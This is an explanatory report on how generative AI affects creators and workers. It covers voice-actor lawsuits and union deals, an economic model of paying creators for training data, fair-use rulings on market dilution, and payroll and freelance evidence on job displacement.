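In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken, of the federal court in Manhattan, let the actors pursue claims for breach of contract and under New York's laws on the commercial use of a person's voice and deceptive business practices. He also allowed a narrow copyright claim about an original recording. He rejected their federal trademark claims and held that copyright in a recording doesn't prevent someone from imitating the voice in it. The ruling decided only which claims could go ahead, so it awarded the actors nothing.

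The surviving contract claim depends on what the buyers promised. An actor who signed away all rights for a single fee would have no such promise to rely on, even if the software copied her voice just as closely.

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) after finding that companies had turned her audiobook recordings into a text-to-speech voice without her permission. It ruled that her rights covered an AI voice if listeners could connect it to her, and that owning the recordings didn't entitle a company to license her voice for AI. The award was 25 times what the Chinese narrator Shen Anyu used to make in an ordinary month. Few freelancers would find a lawsuit worthwhile for much less, given the time and legal fees.

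Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, sued TikTok's owner in 2021 over the app's text-to-speech voice. TikTok replaced the voice, and the two sides settled on undisclosed terms.

A performer has a harder case if the company says it used somebody else's voice. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her, although the company said the voice came from another actress. David Greene, a former American radio host, sued Google in early 2026 over a voice in its NotebookLM software, and Google said it had hired a professional actor. An American appeals court ruled in 1988 that the singer Bette Midler could sue Ford over an advertisement that deliberately imitated her voice, but the ruling depended on her voice being distinctive and widely known. An anonymous phone-menu narrator would struggle to meet that test, however much work she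 lost to a similar synthetic voice.

### What has changed in work and pay?

Game performers' minimum rates will have risen by about 26% by November 2027, with a 15.17% rise on ratification and three later rises of 3%. But the strike was about AI, so these rises are poor evidence of what it achieved. The gain specific to the strike is payment for replicas, and nobody seems to have published how much studios have paid. According to Slator, SAG-AFTRA plans to use the reports on replica use to find employers who break the rules, so the union may eventually be able to add up the payments.

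NAVA's survey found that the share of voice actors who knew they had lost work to AI rose from about 15% to 21% in the year that included the game agreement. That doesn't show that the agreement failed, because the survey includes the whole trade, even narration and phone menus that no union contract covers, and NAVA didn't separate union jobs from others.

The film studios' promises are even harder to judge, because the studios said they weren't yet using the synthetic performers whose use they promised to limit. Micro-dramas, serials made for phones that in China are now mostly made by AI, would be a more demanding test, but the 2026 agreement doesn't set full terms for them. If a studio starts making them on more than an experimental basis, SAG-AFTRA can ask for talks. If the talks fail, it can publish advice for performers who negotiate on their own.

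## Would paying creators for training data protect them?

Paying creators for training data could raise their incomes without protecting their sales. In one recent economic model, a platform that has to pay creators for their data sells less of their work than one that takes the data for free. But known payments look much smaller than the model assumes, and American courts haven't settled whether AI developers have to pay.

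The case for payment is that developers trained AI on creators' work, so creators should share in the revenue. A right to refuse should also help them, since a developer that needs their work would have to offer terms they can accept.

### How payment can cost a creator her sales

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform that sells creators' work alongside its own AI, as the image libraries Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. It has two creators, one better than the other, and many buyers with different tastes. A buyer compares:

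gain from a creator's work = quality − price − mismatch with the buyer's taste

gain from AI work = quality − price

AI trained on both creators' work can match any taste exactly. Its quality is a base level plus half of each creator's quality. The platform sets one price for all human work and another for AI work. Each creator receives a share of her own sales and pays a cost to stay on the platform. If she leaves, the platform can no longer train its AI on her work.

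Luo and colleagues compare two sets of rules. Without payment, a creator who joins must let the AI train on her work, and the platform keeps everything the AI earns. With payment, she can refuse, and the platform divides a share of its AI revenue equally among the creators who agree.

A creator who isn't paid for her training data still has some protection because the platform needs that data. The platform would rather sell AI work, since it keeps the whole price, and it can steer buyers towards AI by making human work more expensive. But if it raises the price of human work too far, the weaker creator can no longer cover her costs and leaves, which makes the AI worse. The platform therefore stops at the price where she just breaks even.

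Paying a creator for training data gives her a reason to stay on the platform that doesn't depend on sales. The platform can then raise the price of human work until nobody buys from her, and still train on what she made.

### A worked example

Suppose the weaker creator's quality is 0.6, the stronger one's is 0.8, and the AI's base quality is 0. Creators receive half of revenue, and each creator's cost of staying on the platform is 5% of her quality, or 0.03 and 0.04.

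The results hold only if both creators could have sold their work before AI arrived. That requires the stronger creator's quality to be less than 2.41 times the weaker one's, and here it is 1.33 times. The cost rate must also be no higher than 0.073 in this case, and it is 0.05.

| | Before AI | AI, creators unpaid | AI, creators paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
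| Price of AI work | | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| Buyers who choose the stronger creator | 45% | 33% | 5% |
| Buyers who choose AI | | 55% | 95% |
| Weaker creator's data income | | 0 | 0.166 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 0.014 | 0 | 0.136 |
| Stronger creator's income after costs | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.145 |
| Platform's profit | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
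| Buyers' total gain | 0.133 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

When creators aren't paid for training data, the weaker creator sells to 12.7% of buyers at 0.473 and keeps half the revenue, or 0.03, which exactly covers her cost. At a price of 0.50, she would sell to only 10% of buyers and earn 0.025, so she would leave. The platform's profit would drop from 0.49 to at most 0.08, because AI trained on one creator can't match every taste and can't sell alongside her work.

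In the paid case, the weaker creator loses all her customers, because even a buyer whose taste matches hers perfectly would lose 0.15 by paying 0.75 for her work. She is still much better off, because each creator gets a quarter of the 0.665 that AI brings in, more than five times what it costs her to stay. The AI is no better or cheaper than in the unpaid case.

Better AI sharpens the contrast between paid and unpaid creators. If the AI's base quality rose from 0 to 0.1, unpaid creators would sell as much as before at the same price, while paid creators would sell nothing but would each receive 0.20 for their data.

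The platform earns less when it pays creators, so in this example it would pay them only if the law required it. Buyers lose almost everything they used to gain.

Whether payment protects creators depends largely on its size. Luo and colleagues give creators the same share of AI revenue as of their own sales, and leave open what happens if the platform can choose a different rate. The example suggests that the platform could price both creators out, sell AI work to everyone for 0.70 and pay the creators 0.03 and 0.04, just enough to keep them. It would make 0.63, more than it earns by paying nothing. The creators would have no sales and no gain, so a right to payment helps them only if someone other than the platform sets a decent rate.

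Dividing the payments by each creator's contribution to the AI's quality wouldn't restore any sales. It would cut the weaker creator's data income to about 0.143 and raise the stronger creator's to 0.190. Harder-to-use AI would help more. If buyers had to spend effort worth more than about 0.24 to get the right result from the AI, the weaker creator would start selling again, even if creators were still paid for training data.

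### Can creators really take their data away?

The model fits image libraries best because they often set one price for everybody's work. Voice actors negotiate their own fees, and creators on fan platforms set their own subscription prices. A platform can't price them out in the same way, though it could recommend them less.

It also assumes that the platform's AI can't sell without its own creators' work. That was doubtful at the art site DeviantArt. Its image generator, DreamUp, was a version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a huge set of images from the internet, according to Synthedia's *Deviant Art Bans AI Models from Using Website Images*. An artist who left the site would have done little to weaken the model. Likewise, one narrator's recordings are a tiny part of a speech model's training data. But a star whose name and voice sell a digital replica has much more power to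 refuse.

Many creators can't withdraw their work. Voice actors often sign away their rights permanently, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the threat to leave is weaker when a platform keeps old work forever. Their model also has only two creators, so each one's data is vital. Losing one photographer would barely affect a large image library. To put pressure on it, contributors would have to leave together, which is difficult for self-employed people who have no union.

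Some creators hold back their work. Lin's study of DeviantArt followed 4,947 artists who didn't use AI and whose work the site had featured. Digital artists' uploads fell 21% relative to craft artists' by Lin's highest estimate, and 10% to 19% by other calculations. The true drop may be larger, because some artists had deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data.

Lin also checked 1,467 of these artists who had professional Instagram accounts. They posted less on DeviantArt but showed no clear change on Instagram, which suggests they were still making art but keeping it off the site that had launched the AI. The Instagram estimate, a 6% fall, is imprecise, with a margin of error from an 18% fall to an 8% rise.

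The protest won artists some control over their work. DeviantArt changed its terms within hours of the backlash, according to Artnet News' *DeviantArt’s New A.I. Generator Angers Artists*, and Lin reports that after two days the site excluded members' art from training by default. Digital artists still posted less on average over the 14 months Lin studied. The right to refuse evidently didn't restore their trust, at least once the site had already offered their work for training.

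Photographers reacted more strongly in another case that Lin describes. After a stock image site released 25,000 pictures for AI research, the people who took them cut their new uploads by 40%. Professionals and popular photographers cut back the most. Platforms that depend on a steady supply of new professional work therefore have some reason to fear a withdrawal, as the model assumes.

### What have creators been paid?

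Figures for what individual contributors receive are hard to find, and the few public prices are low. Reuters reported in April 2024 that the image library Freepik had licensed most of its 200 million pictures to two technology companies at 2 to 4 cents a picture. At 3 cents, a photographer's 2,000 pictures would have brought in $60, of which she would get $20 if the library passed on a third. Bloomberg reported the same month that Adobe was offering contributors $120 for sets of short videos of everyday actions, or about $2.62 a minute on average.

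Shutterstock's Contributor Fund inspired the payment rule in Luo and colleagues' model. According to Chaimanowong, Shutterstock licenses its collection to AI developers and gives contributors a percentage of the revenue, in proportion to how much each supplied. Paying by volume lets someone claim a bigger share by uploading thousands of AI pictures. The library would then be paying for poor training material.

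Voice companies tend to pay for the use of a person's digital replica rather than for training data. ElevenLabs, for example, pays people who put a copy of their voice in its library when customers use that voice. Actors whose recordings only helped train the underlying model get none of this income.

These payments are too small to work as they do in the model. If a photographer gets $20 for her data, she still needs sales to make her work worthwhile, so a library that wants new pictures from her has to leave her some customers. Payment would reduce her sales only if it were large enough to live on.

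Companies that own a lot of material have received large sums for it. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI spent about $250 million on data from The Wall Street Journal. The size of the deal doesn't show what any individual writer received.

### Do other models agree?

Chaimanowong's model gives a more hopeful result for people who make work by hand, because each work earns more when its segment is less crowded. The platform in the model can't tell AI work from human work. Making something by hand costs money, while AI produces random content for free, so AI floods the common kinds of work and leaves niche kinds scarce. With one plausible setting, a creator earns half as much if a segment has four times as many works as its share of the audience would justify.

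The platform can increase its own profit by sharing some revenue with certain creators, which encourages more people to make valuable work by hand. AI users in the model can't choose what the software produces, so a bonus for scarce work should mostly go to people who make that work by hand. But current image generators follow instructions well, so an operator could request whatever earned the bonus.

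Ai and colleagues consider a platform that buys human work and uses AI to produce the rest of what its audience wants. The AI can produce more when the platform buys more human work, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a platform needs 100 videos and its AI can make 5 times the square root of the number of human videos. It would need about 61 human videos, and AI would supply the other 39. If the AI were four times as productive, the platform would need only about 17 human videos.

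Ai and colleagues prove that human work never disappears from any field in their model, but this follows largely from their assumption that AI can make nothing without it. The model also represents each field as a single combined creator, so a field could survive even if most of the people in it lost their jobs.

Their other main finding is that data brokers, companies that buy from creators and sell to platforms, reduce both the platform's revenue and the total benefit to everyone. This happens because large contracts signed in advance distort what creators are willing to produce. Paying creators through an image library that licenses its archive might cause a similar problem.

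The three models differ mainly in what the payment is for. In Luo and colleagues' model, creators get paid because the AI learned from their existing work, so the platform doesn't need to sell that work. In the other two, the platform pays people to make something new. If the aim is to keep performers working, paying them for new recordings is probably safer than giving them a share of AI revenue for old ones.

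### Market dilution in court

American developers don't need permission to copy a work if the copying is fair use. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists what courts consider: the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

The effect on the market was central in Kadrey v. Meta, in which authors sued over the use of their books to train Llama, Meta's language model. In 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the training was fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a summary of the case, describes three kinds of harm that the court considered:

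- Llama might reproduce the books and so replace them, but the court found that it didn't output a meaningful amount of their text.
- The authors might lose licence fees for training. The court held that they had no right to control that market. The argument is also circular, since a developer owes a fee only if the use isn't fair.
- Llama might help people produce a flood of competing books that copy nobody's text, and so reduce sales of human ones. This is market dilution, and the judge thought its effect would depend on the type of work.

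The authors who sued lost on dilution because they offered almost no evidence. Winters and Mechling (2025) report in *From Input to Impact* that any "meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" would have got the plaintiffs past this stage of the case. Researchers have since found that revenue per book fell among self-published novels. This is the kind of evidence the judge wanted, although it doesn't prove that AI caused the fall.

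Another judge in the same district had just rejected the theory in Bartz v. Anthropic. He held that copyright law doesn't protect authors from competing books that don't infringe their rights, according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over its downloading of pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use.

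Critics of the dilution theory think it would change copyright far beyond AI. The Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to creative work, argues that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The same rule could apply to a human novelist, who also learns from other people's books and then competes with them. Supporters can reply that the damage comes from the scale of the competition, and no novelist writes thousands of books a month.

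No appeals court has ruled on dilution by generative AI yet. In July 2026 the Kadrey judge told the plaintiffs to wait before appealing, so that an appeals court could consider the issue together with related cases, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. On 29 September a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. It was the first American appeals ruling on AI training and fair use, but the judges stressed that the case didn't involve generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

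The next important ruling may come in New York, where authors and other rights holders are suing OpenAI. The company asked for judgment in its favour in September, arguing that at most 0.00007% of the ChatGPT conversations in its logs reproduced text from the authors' books, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026). This argument addresses the complaint about copied text but not the one about dilution, which doesn't require any copying in the output. Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents rights holders, has told the court that developers already buy licences for training, so taking the work for free harms a real market.

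A court win for authors would push developers towards licences, and the money would go to whoever owns the copyright. Novelists usually own theirs. But if a narrator sold all rights in her recordings for a single fee, her former client could collect the payment for training a synthetic voice on them.

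## What do these markets show about AI replacing labour more widely?

Creator markets are a useful warning for people who sell separate pieces of digital work that a buyer can check quickly, but a poor guide to how many jobs AI will remove across an economy. American payroll records show no widespread job losses up to June 2026, but employment among young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of others their age.

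Creators can be treated as an early test because AI can already supply their product and their clients can switch to it within weeks. The result would carry over to accountants or nurses only if AI were as close a substitute for their work as a cloned voice is for a narrator's, and if their employers or customers cared as little about who did the work. Employers would also need to be able to stop paying workers as easily as creators' clients can, and workers would need similar chances of finding other work.

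Even creators differ from one another on these points. Illustrators on Pixiv lost attention within months, while the first AI hosts on Tmall sold barely more than a page with no livestream did.

### Tasks rather than jobs

Economists often study automation by splitting jobs into tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out a widely used version, which starts from a simple equation:

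total pay = value of output × labour's share of that value

When machines take over tasks, labour's share of income falls, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But automation also makes production cheaper, so output can grow and employers may need more people for the tasks machines can't do (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines raise labour's share again (the reinstatement effect).

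In the simplest case, the tasks lie on a scale from N − 1 to N, and people have the biggest advantage over machines at the top. Machines do everything up to a point I, and people do the rest:

labour's share = N − I

If N is 1 and I is 0.4, people receive 60% of the value, or $60 million in a market worth $100 million. If automation raises I to 0.55, their share drops to 45%, and the market would have to grow by a third for them to earn $60 million again. If new tasks then raise N to 1.05, their share recovers to 50%, and the market would have to grow by only 20% from its original size to reach the same earnings.

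That growth may not come. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that automation can reduce total demand for labour when the workers it replaces are poorly paid and the machine is only slightly better than they are. AI livestream hosts may be an example, since they save a shop only about $10 to $17 an hour.

AI narration saves far more, and it did expand output by tens of thousands of audiobooks. Narrators gained little because software did the only task they would have done on those books. Cheaper production helps workers only if the extra output still includes tasks for them.

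### One voice actor's week

Suppose a voice actor works 40 hours a week. She earns $1,500 from 15 hours of recording and spends the other 25 hours on auditions, editing and invoices, which nobody pays for directly.

| Task (invented figures) | Pay before AI | Pay after AI | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online courses and corporate videos | $600 | $150 | Most clients use software |
| A game character | $400 | $300 | The studio generates the pick-ups |
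| Advertisements with a director | $500 | $625 | A client whose other costs fell orders more ads |
| Checking synthetic narration | $0 | $150 | New task, two hours at $75 |
| Auditions, editing and invoices | $0 | $0 | Software saves her five hours |
| Total | $1,500 | $1,225 | |

She loses $550 to automation but gains $125 from extra demand and $150 from the new task, so her income falls by 18%. The five hours that software saves her earn her nothing unless she finds clients to fill them.

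A narrator replaced by AI may not get the new task of checking its narration, because the client could give that to an audio editor. The framework counts total pay for labour, so it can show a full recovery even if the people who lost the old tasks get none of the new ones. Many of the new tasks in the creator economy go to operators, such as the programmer behind Neuro-sama or the lyricist behind Xania Monet.

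Freelance job posts give some evidence of new tasks and extra demand. Chin and colleagues found that content-writing posts on Upwork fell more than twice as fast as posts overall between 2023 and 2025, while video and animation's share of posts grew by about a third. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher on AI-related posts than on other posts of the same type in the same month. Clients may be buying more video because AI has made the rest of a campaign cheaper, or because AI video wasn't good enough at the time.

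### Creators and three other occupations

The table compares creators with customer support agents, software developers and care workers. Its entries are rough judgements about typical jobs, and conditions vary by country.

| Feature | Creators | Customer support | Software | Care work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital output | Almost all | Almost all | Almost all | Very little, apart from conversation and records |
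| Contract length | One job, a licence of some weeks or a monthly subscription | Mostly open-ended employment | Mostly open-ended employment, some freelance projects | Mostly employment, often with high turnover |
| Ease of checking quality | Easy for a recording, harder for a live host | Fairly easy, though often after the customer has suffered | Tests catch many faults, others appear months later | Hard, and mistakes can injure people |
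| Buyer wants a particular person | No for a phone menu, strongly for a favourite streamer | Rarely | Sometimes, if the developer knows the system | Often |
| Legal protection | Little outside union contracts | Ordinary employment law | Ordinary employment law | Employment law, often with staffing rules |

Customer support is the closest match to anonymous creator work such as corporate narration. The output is digital, and callers mostly want their problem solved, whoever solves it. But the contracts are very different. A company can simply stop booking a narrator, while it has to dismiss a support agent or wait for her to leave. A company that buys its support from an outside contractor can switch to AI almost as fast as a narrator's client can.

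Errors also do more harm in some jobs than in others. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, argue that a tool has to be nearly flawless to replace a worker, while a tool that assists an expert can be useful despite many faults. In creator markets, errors do unusually little harm. If a synthetic narrator mispronounces a name, the client notices and generates the sentence again for a fraction of a cent. A support agent's wrong promise of a refund costs the company money, and a carer's mistake with medicines could kill somebody. Creators therefore lose work to AI that would not be good enough to replace workers in many other jobs.

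Acemoglu and colleagues think the core tasks of health workers and teachers are ill-suited to full automation, at least for now, because these tasks require dexterity, judgement and situational understanding. Creator markets give one reason to doubt this, since fans pay for the company of AI characters, and company is part of what a care worker provides. A care home could keep its staff for washing and lifting residents and use software for most of the conversation.

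Weak legal protection makes creators a special case. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes gig workers as both displaced and unprotected. Some creators are also unusual in having audiences who want a particular person, which protects them, whereas few software developers have customers who would follow them to another company.

### What payroll records show

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026) uses its data to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and splits them into five groups.

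Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

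The drop came from less hiring rather than more dismissals. Using records of how people use the chatbot Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the drop was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them work.

The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap, and there are good reasons for caution. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths halves, from about 18% to 9%, after accounting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, though by late 2022 they had only returned to their position before the boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

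Government employment records show a similar pattern to the payroll data. The US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industries, again mainly through fewer hires. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to changes in interest rates.

### Studies that find little effect

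Danish data seem to contradict the idea that AI caused these losses. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support and software, to official records of pay and hours. It used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. It ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

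Young Danes in exposed occupations also lost ground, but no more at workplaces that had adopted AI than at others. This is the best evidence that something other than AI caused at least part of the decline. However, the data end in December 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

The Danish method also wouldn't detect the kind of loss creators describe. A narrator loses work when her client adopts AI, whether or not she uses it herself. Comparing narrators who use chatbots with those who don't could show no difference even if both groups had lost half their jobs.

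Other studies find no clear effect on overall employment. Yale's Budget Lab says its data show "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that exposure to AI doesn't appear to be driving the weak job market for young graduates.

Findings like these rule out less displacement than they seem to. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, draw on surveys in which American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours and saved 1.4% to 2.2% of their total work hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, total employment would have fallen by only about 2%, which is hard to detect in a household survey.

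Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison and could not rule out a loss of up to about 0.39 hours of work for each hour done with AI. Workers save about 0.36 hours for each hour of use, so all the saved time could have become lost jobs. This calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure, which may be wrong. Meng and Chen also note that young workers in exposed jobs fell behind by similar amounts around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI.

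Total pay could rise without workers getting most of the benefit. According to ProMarket, Makridis and Johnston found that production, employment and wages rose in industries exposed to generative AI, but most of the extra revenue went to profits. In the task framework, labour's share can fall while total pay rises.

### Artists in the United States

Christos Makridis also studied artists separately in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), the closest thing to a national study of creators. He compared more exposed artistic occupations with less exposed ones from 2017 to 2024, using a federal survey of employers and a household survey that includes the self-employed.

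Earnings in the more exposed occupations didn't fall relative to those in other occupations through 2023, and some estimates showed a small rise. In some versions of the analysis, employment in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023, but the pattern wasn't consistent.

Working hours changed more clearly than earnings. In his summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis suggests that artists may be doing more drafts and experiments without higher pay. If an artist earned $1,000 for a 40-hour week and now earns the same for 44 hours, her hourly pay has dropped from $25 to about $22.70.

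His measure of exposure counts tasks that language models can help with, so it is of little use for judging the effect of voice cloning. Actors score about 0.18 and craft artists about 0.27, according to Fox Business' *How AI exposure is reshaping jobs in creative fields*. If voice actors are classed as actors in the data, they are among the less exposed occupations, even though software can do a whole narration job. Demirci and colleagues' study of freelance job posts had the same weakness.

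The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay in the first year after ChatGPT, but convincing AI video and cheap cloned voices mostly came later.

### Counting the self-employed

Official statistics can miss most of the losses in a market like voice acting. Surveys of employers count people on a payroll, and ADP's sample contains only full-time employees. Suppose an agency employs ten illustrators and pays 20 freelancers a total of $200,000 a year. If it halves its freelance budget and keeps its staff, a survey of employers will count ten illustrators both before and after. A household survey may still count all 30 people as working illustrators, although the freelancers have together lost $100,000 a year.

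Household surveys can pick up the lost income if they cover self-employed earnings, but small samples make it hard to see in a small trade. They also usually assign each person to one main occupation, so a narrator who takes a part-time job in a shop may be listed as a shop assistant, with no record of her lost voice work. Tax records that follow the same people's self-employment income for several years would be better.

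Data from freelance platforms have the opposite problem, because a worker's move to other work can show up as a loss. In a study described by Knowledge at Wharton, Yiu, Raj and Seamans followed 312,143 freelancers on a large marketplace. After ChatGPT's release, established freelancers applied for 51% to 62% fewer jobs, and those in the fields most threatened by AI were more likely to move into new categories of work. Yet total earnings and contracts on the platform stayed steady.

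Comparing two occupations can make moves between them look even worse. If there are 100 copywriters and 100 video editors, and ten copywriters become editors, copywriting shrinks by 10% and video editing grows by 10%. The difference-in-differences estimate would be a gap of 20 percentage points, even though nobody has lost a job. The new editors may earn less, but only data on the same people's pay would show that.

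Some of the 19% gap among young American workers could come from this double counting. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of young workers in 2022, so the 11% fall in those occupations reduced total youth employment by about 6 points. Growth in other occupations added back about 4 points, for an overall fall of roughly 2%. Employment rose in every older age group over the same period, so young workers lost ground, but by much less than 19%.

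### Early sign or special case?

The best argument that creator markets show early what will happen to other workers is that every freelance job is a new hire. Suppose AI leads buyers everywhere to cut new hiring by a fifth. A voice actor who finds each job separately loses a fifth of her work within a year. A company with 100 employees, where a fifth leave each year, would hire 16 replacements instead of 20, leaving it with 96 employees after one year and about 87 after five. The same cut in hiring would therefore reduce freelance work much faster than payroll employment. In the American data, the losses have so far come through hiring, which fits this argument.

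Data from freelance platforms also suggest that experience may protect people less than payroll data imply. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts up to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, skills, credentials and reputation became about 7.8% less important in predicting who got work in the categories most exposed to AI, relative to unexposed ones, and clients shifted towards cheaper workers. The data exclude freelancers who had closed their accounts. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* describes an earlier study in which top freelancers had the largest setbacks.

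Experienced employees may be doing better partly because they already have their jobs. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had cut hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI without a similar cut for older people.

The best argument that creators are too unusual to generalize from is that people have limited hours to watch and listen, so a million extra songs mostly compete for the same attention. Demand in other markets may have much more room to grow. A company that could never afford custom software might order a lot of it at a tenth of the price, and somebody would still have to decide what it should do. In the task framework, the displacement effect is strong and the productivity effect is weak for creators, while both could be strong for software developers.

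Most employees' tasks are also harder to separate from one another. A client can replace one reading of a script without affecting anything else. An office manager may write letters, settle arguments and remember why the company stopped using a supplier, so software that writes the letters does only part of her job. Chin and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that AI can take single tasks out of jobs whose tasks are loosely connected, but may leave jobs with tightly connected tasks intact.

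The objection about demand is a good reason not to use the size of creators' losses as a forecast, but it doesn't weaken the argument about timing. If freelancers' losses are an early sign of wider ones, employers in exposed occupations should start to hire fewer experienced people too, beginning in jobs like customer support. If the gap is still confined to people in their early twenties after several more years of better AI, creators were probably a special case.
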